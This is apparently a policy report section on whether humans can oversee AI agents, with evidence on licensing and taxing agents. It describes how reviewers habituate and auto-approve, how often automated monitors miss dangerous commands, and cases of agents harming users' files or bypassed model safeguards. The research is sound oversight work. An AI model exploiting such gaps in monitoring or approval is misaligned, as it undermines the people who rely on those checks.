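The time programmers spent on a task was a better sign than their confidence of whether they had fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. A visible failure also made them more careful, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. The numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, an overseer's attention may lapse after the agent gets a single task right.

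### How often users approve, interrupt and stop checking

In everyday use, rather than in tests, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. It is more telling that some 62% of users have at some point turned off the checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

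More experienced users let agents run without approval more often. In an earlier Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. They seem to shift from approving the agent's actions to monitoring them. That may be a sensible use of their time, but the figures don't measure whether they interrupt at the right moments.

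People who check agents' work carefully often check only part of it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reading the code won't reveal that the agent deleted a folder or opened a file of passwords. Developers who knew of security incidents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't, so warnings alone may not help much.

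In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes that agents had proposed for public software projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in each reviewer's first tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Improvements in the agents' code during those months of 2025 could have justified both changes, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. But approvals rose much more with a reviewer's own experience than with the date, which suggests habit rather than better code.

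Some of these lapses do real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the user approved a request that didn't explain what the command would do to the files. (A few reports involved both.)

Developers also take shortcuts that work most of the time. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, and found that some treat passed tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Dissanayake and colleagues designed their hidden defects to get past that shortcut.

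### Does using agents wear away the skill to oversee them?

Margaret Mitchell argued in 2025 against building fully autonomous agents, and she now doubts that people can keep control of less autonomous ones without a lot of help. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) claim in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer".

They argue that people who hand work to an agent practice it less and gradually lose the knowledge needed to recognize a mistake. Beginners may never acquire it. Because the agent is usually right, people also stop following what it is doing and have to catch up in a hurry when something goes wrong. Their last concern is that a company may train the next version of the agent on people's approvals. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, this will train the agent to write smooth summaries.

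Mitchell and colleagues report no experiment of their own. Much of the evidence they cite on skill consists of users' own accounts, and the brain measurements come from people writing essays. A study of Polish endoscopists by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) is more persuasive. It compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after their clinics introduced it for other patients. The share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other things, such as workload, may also have changed at the clinics in those months, but the fall is worryingly large for experienced doctors.

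There is little evidence about agents in particular. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers who often delegated work to agents were no better or worse at fixing hidden defects than those who rarely did, though a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate effect. Programming knowledge did seem to matter, as beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. If agents do weaken programming skill, oversight will also get worse.

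One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to be wary of search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives the user a page to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize a step in a plan already under way. The distinction is fair, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. Some hope that better-trained agents will make overseers unnecessary, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown such agents can be built. Even so, an agent that rarely fails requires less skill from its overseers overall, but more when it does fail.

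### Blame without control

If overseers miss most mistakes, a rule that designates an overseer may mainly determine who gets the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto complain that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act presumes people of "almost superhuman capacities", and fear that the overseer will often be merely symbolic.

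The best-known example is a fatal accident in Arizona in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. Investigators faulted both the driver and Uber, which had done too little to make sure that its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had some control, with a working brake and a duty to watch the road, but Uber had designed a job that people are known to do badly.

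From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and that some managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

Overseers who have real control can also use it to serve their employer. In an experiment by the European Commission's research service, 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending followed a discriminatory AI system's advice as readily as a fair system's, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A recruiter whose bonus depends on speed, for example, may not protect job applicants.

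Approval requests for agents could easily create the same problem. If an employee approves a command to run a script without being able to see what the script does, and the script causes damage, the company's records will show that a person authorized it. A law could prevent this by letting a company rely on an employee's approval in its defense only if it can show that the employee had the time, information and authority to refuse. That would still leave someone to answer for a decision and would give companies a reason to pay for better oversight.

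### Fewer and better-timed approvals

The most popular remedy is to ask humans for approval less often. One method is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can't damage anything important, and require approval only for actions outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84%. The method works only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly.

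Another method is to ask people to approve a plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests, so they are clearly reading the plans. But they may reject many of them over taste, so the figure doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one. An agent may also depart from a plan that people have approved.

Asking people for approval less often saves time, but there is little evidence that it makes them more careful. In Yan's experiment, another group had an AI reviewer that let routine actions through and referred the rest, including all seven excessive ones. These participants made 10 decisions instead of 18, yet they blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, slightly fewer than the people who reviewed every action. A third group, to which Yan added some people without random assignment, wrote standing rules in advance,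 such as never letting the assistant delete anything. This group blocked only about 40%. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions referred to them. Fewer requests may help more in long sessions, where Anthropic's testers did worst.

The design of an approval request also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. Refusing an agent's action should therefore be as easy as approving it. The request should also state the action's effect and whether anyone can undo it.

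### Training and planted errors

Evidence that training helps is encouraging but weak. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public switched from their own answer to an AI system's wrong one in 9.0% of cases, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US Military Academy. But the academy selects its cadets carefully, and they differ from the public in age and education, so their training may not explain the difference.

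Feedback looks more promising. Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers which of their first three solutions had failed. The programmers then fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28% in the first half. Some of the gain may have come from practice, and nobody knows whether it would last a week. Feedback takes little effort to give, but most overseers never get any, because the mistakes they miss may not come to light for months.

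A company can test an overseer by inserting a known mistake into an agent's work, checking whether the overseer catches it, and removing the mistake if the overseer misses it. Airport security uses the same method, adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an overseer who misses an error should take a break, change tasks or be retrained.

Planted errors may also help simply by making mistakes less rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images of cluttered luggage for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Someone overseeing an agent that seldom fails is also looking for something rare.

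A company needs to plant a fair number of errors to estimate its reviewers' catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 70%. A department could easily check 100 planted errors in a month, though one reviewer couldn't do it in a week. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could turn such tests into employee monitoring, and that employees would then learn to look for planted errors instead of real ones. Nobody seems to have measured how much the method improves the supervision of agents.

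### Reversible actions and automated monitors

An overseer who can undo an action doesn't have to notice the problem immediately. Backups and a delay before emails go out are simple ways to allow this. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers mentioned firm limits, visible actions or a way to reverse what the agent had done.

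Companies can also use an automated monitor, a program (often another AI model) that checks each action an agent is about to take and then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's monitor blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the monitor had let through, so using both would have stopped 943.

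Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. This comparison is weaker because the two groups of users may have been doing different work and because an AI model judged the harm. In a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the monitor missed 12% of deliberately difficult cases before improvements and 7% after.

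A monitor that flags actions for people to review could solve much of the capacity problem. Suppose six of the 6,000 hourly actions are harmful, and the monitor flags 2% of all actions, including 89% of the harmful ones. People would then have 120 actions to review each hour instead of 6,000.

| Arrangement | Reviewers | Harmful actions stopped per hour | Harmless actions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
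| People check everything and catch 13.6% | 50 | 0.8 of 6 | All of them wait |
| People check everything and catch 60% | 50 | 3.6 of 6 | All of them wait |
| The monitor flags 2%, and a person catches 60% of the harmful ones | 1 | 3.2 of 6 | About 115 wait |
| The monitor blocks everything it flags | 0 | 5.3 of 6 | About 115 don't happen |

One person with a monitor does almost as well as 50 people without one, and may do better still, because about one in 22 of the actions they review is harmful, rather than one in 1,000. Letting that person release flagged actions allows harmless work to go ahead, but it also lets through two harmful actions each hour. That tradeoff makes sense for coffee orders. For deleting customer records, the company would do better to keep flagged actions blocked until someone has investigated properly.

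The 89% figure applies to plainly dangerous commands, and a monitor will probably do worse on actions that are harmful only in context, such as paying the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Given how its own testers performed, that advice is worth following only if the reviewer gets more time and information than an ordinary approval request provides.

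## Does licensing improve safety, and what does it do to competition?

Licensing depends less than human oversight on reviewers staying alert, because an authority examines the product before anyone uses it. No country has licensed AI agents for long enough to measure the results, so the best evidence comes from medicines and occupations, which have needed licenses for generations, and from rules that raised technology companies' costs. In June 2026 the US government also tried something close to a license on one company's AI models.

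### The drug law of 1962

American companies have had to show that new drugs are safe since 1938, the year after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected it within 180 days. In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a drug, and to prove that the drug worked.

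Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To see whether the number would have fallen anyway, he used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate new drugs to the size of the market and the number of drugs already developed. From that relationship, he predicted about 41 new drugs a year without the law, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. He also estimated that patients lost much more by going without useful drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5–10% on their drug purchases.

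Fifteen years of data is a weak basis for a forecast, and the thalidomide disaster of 1961–62 might have made drug companies more cautious even without a new law. But British companies had the same scare and a milder law, and the US went from introducing 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 to 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. The US law doesn't seem to have removed many useless drugs, either. Mulligan (2021) notes in *Peltzman Revisited* that drugs the American Medical Association judged ineffective had a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before it.

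This is serious evidence against requiring companies to prove that a product is useful, but much weaker evidence against requiring them to prove it is safe, because Peltzman left drug safety out of the paper. The best-known success of American drug licensing also came before the 1962 law. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide, but the FDA kept it off the US market under the 1938 rules. Its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept rejecting the application as incomplete, which restarted the FDA's deadline each time. An authority that tested AI agents only for danger, and had to decide by a deadline, would be more like the FDA under the 1938 rules than under the 1962 law.

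### Approving bad drugs and rejecting good ones

A drug trial can make a useless drug look effective by luck, or fail to show that a good one works. The usual American standard allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. Lowering that chance means rejecting more good drugs, unless the trial gets bigger. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat used data on the burden of each disease to find the threshold that minimizes the expected harm from both errors (*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, 2019). For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. The 2.5% standard was therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer, and a single safety test for all AI agents would likewise be too strict for some and too lenient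 for others.

Hiring more reviewers can reduce delay without lowering the standard. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for staff, in return for review deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs approved under the new system caused the loss of at most about 56,000. But the deadlines may have caused some mistakes. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found the same year that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems later. More than half of new drugs now go through expedited programs or get special designations, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), so the delays of the 1960s are a poor guide to how much delay licensing must cause today.

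Approval also misses harms that are too rare or slow for a trial to detect. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and millions of people took it before its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Licensing AI agents would also be a poor safeguard without monitoring after approval.

### Waiting 42 months to compete

Slow approval protects companies that already have permission. The law gave the FDA 180 days to approve a generic drug (a copy of a drug whose patent has expired), but in 2015 the median approval took 42 months. Mulligan points out that nothing enforced the limit. The delay mattered because generics sold for only 6% less than the branded drug when there was one approved generic maker, but 48% less when there were two.

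In 2017 the FDA began to favor applications for drugs with few competitors. It approved 1,754 generics in the next two years, up from 1,286 in the previous two. Retail drug prices, adjusted for inflation, rose by 3.7% in the earlier period and fell by 1.5% in the later one, though changes in Medicaid enrollment may explain part of that fall. These drugs were already familiar, so delaying their approval did little to protect patients. If an AI authority approved a large company's shopping agent in June and a startup's similar agent three years later, shoppers would likewise pay higher prices because of the delay.

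### What happens when the product changes every week

A licensing authority could approve the first version of an agent and know little about the version customers are using months later, because a company can change an agent every week. What doctors learn about a drug after approval remains useful because the molecule stays the same. The FDA aims to finish a standard drug review in about ten months, and an agent updated weekly would change more than 40 times in that period. If each update had a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault within a year would be 41%.

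AI medical devices have mostly avoided this problem because most of them use fixed algorithms. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) praises the FDA's power to recall devices and require changes, but reports that the agency had not authorized any generative AI device. For devices that do change, the FDA now accepts a plan in advance. The maker describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test each one, and can then make them without a new application. Under a similar plan, an agent's provider might promise to rerun 10,000 simulated purchases after every update and to withdraw the update if errors exceeded a set rate. This could work for catching duplicate orders, but it would work less well for a new language model, which may have faults the old tests weren't designed to find.

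Aircraft regulators approve a design and then separately approve the manufacture of copies. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests this as one model for AI and predicts that an AI scheme would be more agile than earlier ones. Software copies are identical, so the difficulty lies entirely in changes to the design. Boeing, for example, made a piece of flight-control software on the 737 MAX more powerful late in development. The US regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and some of the regulator's officials didn't know about the change. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019, in which that software repeatedly pushed the nose down, killed 346 people.

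Agents are easier to license than drugs in one respect, because a company can run an agent through thousands of simulated tasks overnight but needs two years to find out what a drug does to patients over two years. Much of the cost that Peltzman measured came from long trials on people. Approval of AI can be quick if officials ask for little. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a report that eleven Chinese companies got permission to offer generative AI services less than a month after China's rules took effect in August 2023. Those rules are mainly about censorship, however, so the quick approvals are weak evidence of how long a serious safety test would take.

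### Licensed plumbers, midwives and nurses

More than a fifth of American workers need a license, and states often require licenses for different jobs, so economists can compare the results. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in nine of 11 studies, but with better quality in only two of 12.

A later study by Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin, Bradley Larsen and Erik Brynjolfsson used data from a website where people hire plumbers, painters and other home contractors. Customers cared much more about reviews and prices than about licenses. Where licensing laws were stricter, there was less competition and prices were higher, but customers were no more satisfied. In 2023, Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared occupations that some states license and others don't, and estimated that licensing an occupation reduces the value it creates for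 its workers and customers by about 12%. Customers seemed to think that licensed workers were better, but this made up for only 80% of the higher prices.

Customer ratings are a poor measure of rare disasters, since an electrician can leave a fire hazard behind the wall and still get five stars. The evidence for licensing is stronger in a study of midwives by Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020), who compared American states and cities that introduced licenses at different times between 1900 and 1940. They found that deaths of mothers fell by about 7% with licensing. Many midwives had no training and their mistakes could kill, so even a basic test plausibly helped.

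Evidence about nurses is more relevant to clinical agents. In some states, nurse practitioners can treat patients and prescribe without a doctor's supervision. Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found that stricter rules raised the price of a routine child checkup by 3–16%, with no detectable effect on infant mortality or malpractice premiums. That supports letting an agent work without a doctor, but only once someone has shown that it is as safe as a nurse practitioner, who has years of clinical training.

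Occupational licenses raise prices largely by limiting the number of workers, each of whom can serve only so many people. A single licensed AI agent could serve everyone in the country, so licensing need not cause a shortage, but it could leave a few providers with the whole market. If the cost of a license reduced 30 providers to three, those three could charge more, and a fault in one of their agents would affect ten times as many customers on average.

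Members of a profession may also use licensing to keep agents out of it. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practicing dentists, sent at least 47 letters ordering people who weren't dentists, and who often charged less, to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board was not automatically exempt from competition law. Lawyers or doctors on a board that licenses agents would have the same conflict of interest.

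### What data protection rules did to technology firms

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, imposed new duties on almost every company that handles Europeans' personal data. It doesn't require a license, but economists have studied its costs closely.

Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that about a third of the apps left the store because of the law and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how people choose apps, they estimated that consumers' benefit from apps would eventually be about a third lower. They reason that nobody can tell in advance which new app will be a hit, so losing half of the new apps means losing some hits. However, Google was also removing low-quality apps in those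 years. Its store serves the whole world, so the researchers had no large group of unaffected apps for comparison. Their estimate also leaves out the benefit of better privacy.

In a 2018 working paper, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals for young technology companies in the EU and the US before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Relative to the US, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. These effects are large, but they cover only the first months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how officials would enforce the law.

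At least one of the GDPR's effects on competition was mostly temporary. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites, such as companies that place advertisements or count visitors. A week after the EU privacy law took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones such as Google and Facebook, and a measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Both changes had mostly disappeared by the end of 2018, but they persisted in advertising, where regulators were most active.

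These studies make the critics' worry about small firms credible, but they probably overstate the effect of a narrow license, because GDPR applies even to a corner shop's mailing list, while the main bills in Congress would apply to only a few developers. But for a company that needs one, a license is a bigger obstacle than GDPR, because the company has to get it before it starts. Under GDPR, a startup can begin business on its first day and fix its paperwork later.

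### The French firms that stop at 49 employees

Exempting small companies from rules can discourage innovation by those just below the size limit. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied France, where many labor rules apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. Companies just below the limit were less likely to innovate than smaller or larger ones. When demand for their products grew, they increased their innovation less than other companies, presumably because growing would have brought them under the rules. Using an economic model fitted to these patterns, the researchers estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by more than 5%. Almost all of the loss was in minor improvements rather than breakthroughs.

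A license required only above $50 million in revenue could have a similar effect on an AI company with $49 million. The 5% figure doesn't apply to AI companies, because the French rules are about workers' rights and a software company can grow a great deal without hiring anyone, but the effect near the limit probably does. Lawmakers could soften it by phasing in the requirements as a company grows, or avoid it by basing the license on what the agent can do.

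### Does the AI Act cost €10,000 or €400,000?

Forecasts of what the EU's AI Act will cost companies differ widely. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that, for a typical high-risk system that costs €170,000 to develop, compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, or about 5–9% of the development cost in total. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, said the same year that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and that a small company deploying a high-risk system could have to spend up to €400,000.

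Both drew on the same study, which researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies and two consulting firms had done for the Commission. It estimated that meeting the requirements could add up to 17% to the cost of a system. Some of those researchers objected that the think tank had applied the 17% far too widely. They said it was an upper limit for companies that did none of the required work already, and that it applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5–15% of all AI systems. The €31 billion figure therefore looks much too high.

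The €400,000 figure is easier to defend. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of written procedures for design, testing and record keeping. The study estimated that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000 and running it costs about €71,000 a year. A medical device company already has one and would pay little more, but a five-person startup making its first hiring agent could spend more on the procedures than on the agent.

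No one can settle the dispute with actual costs yet, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027. The Act is also less strict than licensing for most of these systems, because the provider usually checks its own compliance and doesn't have to wait for an official's approval.

### How the US government took Fable 5 off the market

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners that defend computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model. The order covered foreigners in the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable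 5* (2026).

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method could yield a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official made a similar complaint, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws as few, minor and previously known.

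The legal basis was doubtful. Commerce told one company in a private letter that it now needed an export license, a method that Just Security says the department has often used to restrict chip sales to China. But Fable's users receive answers, not the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also restricted foreigners from every country, although the rule it cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China. A company sued over the order on June 23.

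Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to find and deal with security problems on its own initiative, tell officials about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models. It had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the process in terms that fit a license, saying the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

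The episode confirms that a government can stop a model running on its provider's servers within hours. Any agent that relied on Fable had to switch models that night or stop. It is much less clear that stopping Fable improved safety. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company had an interest in that finding. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which is hard to explain if the ability itself was the danger.

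People who disagree about licensing disliked the order for much the same reasons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the order "the worst version" of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after release. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* opposes such power altogether, and points out that an executive order earlier that month had ruled out mandatory licensing of advanced models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, takes no side on whether the order was wise, but objects that the company got no due process. The government was also fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of its models, so outsiders could not tell whether the order was a safety decision or a punishment.

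A statute would have helped by defining what counts as too dangerous and specifying who has to prove it. Zweifel-Keegan noted in *A view from DC* that the draft bill Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June gave no agency a veto over a model's release. The July version, the FRONTIER Act, included emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risks, but a minor way around Fable's safeguards would probably not have qualified. Bullock adds that the June draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, about ten times its 2026 budget, so that officials would be less likely to be caught by surprise. The episode should also trouble opponents of licensing, because the executive branch imposed something like a license even though Congress had passed no licensing law.

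### Open-weight models and agents abroad

The order against Fable couldn't restrict Kimi K2.7. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot, has published the files of earlier Kimi models for anyone to download. Customers who can't get a licensed model may therefore use one that no authority has tested. Mulligan describes the same effect in medicine, where people waiting for COVID-19 vaccines turned to potentially harmful remedies outside the FDA's control.

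Nationality is also hard to check online. R Street Institute notes that a foreigner can disguise their location with cheap software, and an American can pass on a model's answers to anyone. A rule about who may use a model is therefore harder to enforce than a rule about what an agent may do in the country where it acts, because governments can enforce the second kind through companies and customers within their reach.

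| Point of control | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Large unlicensed models on rented computers | Small models on a firm's own machines; clouds abroad |
| Payment companies | Payments to companies that sell unlicensed agents | Agents using a customer's card in an ordinary browser; cryptocurrency |
| Large platforms and app stores | Sales of unlicensed agents; special access for them | Agents that people download directly |
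| Businesses that use agents | Unlicensed agents in hospitals, banks and other supervised firms | Criminals and foreign operators |

Cloud companies matter because most small businesses would rent computers to run the best open-weight models. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, takes up about 500 gigabytes even when each parameter is compressed to half a byte. Six AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each couldn't hold it. But a cloud company that respects its customers' privacy can't easily see whether a model is buying coffee or hacking into a bank. For a task like buying coffee, a much smaller model that runs on an office computer is enough.

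Payment companies have a better record as a point of control. Researchers led by Kirill Levchenko bought goods advertised in spam emails, traced the money, and reported in 2011 that a handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the advertised drugs, software and imitation luxury goods they studied. Sellers could replace a blocked website in minutes but had much more trouble finding a new bank. The same approach could cut off a foreign company that sold unlicensed agents to Americans, but it wouldn't identify an agent that used the grocer's card.

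Online gambling shows how long such controls can take to work. In 2006 Congress barred companies from accepting payments for illegal internet gambling. PartyGaming, a large listed company, left the US market at once. Some rivals stayed until 2011, when prosecutors accused them of disguising players' payments as purchases of things like jewelry and golf balls. The law changed the behavior of companies with investors and a reputation to protect, and less cautious companies took their customers.

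Regulators could enforce licensing most easily against businesses that use agents. Inspectors already visit hospitals, for example, and could ask for proof that any agent prescribing drugs there had a license. One difficulty is that developers of open-weight models may have no interest in applying for a license. The hospital, or the company that built the agent on the model, would then have to pay for the tests.

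Requiring licenses for AI agents could do a good deal to curb carelessness by US businesses, but it would not stop an attacker abroad who runs an open-weight model on computers outside US jurisdiction. Protection from that attacker has to come from better defenses and the police.

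## Would a tax on agents reduce harm or reduce productivity?

A tax, unlike the refusal of a license, lets an operator keep using its agent, but it changes how companies work even when their agents harm nobody. Suppose a software company can do a job with $100 of tokens or pay a contractor $105. A 10% token tax raises the agent's price to $110, so the company hires the contractor. The job costs $5 more than it would have without the tax, and the government collects no token tax.

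### A tax at every stage

The main theoretical objection to a tax on agents comes from Diamond and Mirrlees's *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971). It considers a government that can't set a fixed tax bill for each person regardless of behavior, so it has to tax goods and accept some distortion in what people buy. It proves that, under certain conditions, such a government should still avoid taxes that change how firms produce, so that they produce as efficiently as possible. Economists call this production efficiency. It rules out taxes on intermediate goods, which firms buy from each other to use in production.

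Firms that compete hard have no spare profit to cover a tax on their inputs, so they charge consumers more. The government could tax the final product instead. This would raise the same money with the same increase in consumer prices, and would give firms no reason to change their methods.

A tax on every payment by an agent builds up as a product passes from one business to the next. For example, a coffee roaster's agent buys beans for $1,000, the roaster adds $1,000 worth of work, and households' agents buy the coffee for $2,000. If the government taxes each payment at 1%, the beans cost the roaster $1,010 and it charges $2,010 for the coffee. Households pay another $20.10 in tax, for a total of $2,030.10. The price has risen by 1.5%, partly because the second payment includes tax on the first. With five stages that each add $400, the same tax would raise the price by 3%.

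A rival that grows and roasts its own beans pays the tax only once. Even if its costs are $2,008 instead of $2,000, it can sell the coffee for $2,028.08 including tax and win the customers. The extra $8 spent making the coffee is wasted. A tax of about 1.5% on the final sale alone would raise the same $30.10 without favoring either firm. A value-added tax works in much the same way, because each firm gets back the tax it paid on its inputs.

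A serious problem with taxing agents' payments is that agents may buy small services from other agents in long chains, and the tax would apply to each purchase. Companies would then have a reason to build one large agent that does everything itself, even where several specialized agents would do the job better.

### When economists accept a tax on production

Diamond and Mirrlees assumed that a government can tax each kind of good and labor at a separate rate, that it sets those rates well, and that firms earn no pure profit. No real economy meets all these conditions, so their result is a strong presumption that may have exceptions.

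A tax meant only to raise money should normally spare businesses, but a government can still tax them for harm to others. If an agent's duplicate order costs a wholesaler $40, the loss is the same whether the agent works for a household or a grocery, so a corrective tax should cover both.

Another exception arises because governments can't tailor taxes to each kind of worker. *Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) models an economy in which robots replace routine workers and make other workers more productive. In the model, the government can see what people earn but not which type of worker they are. If routine workers earn $20 an hour and the others $50, a generous benefit for people who earn $800 a week will also attract non-routine workers, who can earn that much in 16 hours rather than the 40 a routine worker needs.

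A robot tax makes this less attractive by narrowing the wage gap. If the tax changed hourly wages to $21 for routine workers and $48 for non-routine workers, a non-routine worker would need to work 17.5 hours to match a routine worker's weekly pay of $840. The government could then give routine workers more help without as many non-routine workers cutting their hours to qualify. The tax still makes production less efficient, so the best rate balances that loss against the benefit of better help for routine workers.

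In this model the tax is temporary because it is meant to help older workers who can't change occupation. A 2020 revision of the paper put the best robot tax at 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and zero after that. By then these workers have retired, and the government wants young people to learn non-routine skills. However, each later government would be tempted to extend the tax to help the routine workers of its own time, and if young people expected that, fewer would learn those skills.

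Guerreiro and colleagues reject Bill Gates's reason for taxing robots, which was to replace lost income tax. In their model, automation raises total tax revenue, and the purpose of the robot tax is to narrow the wage gap.

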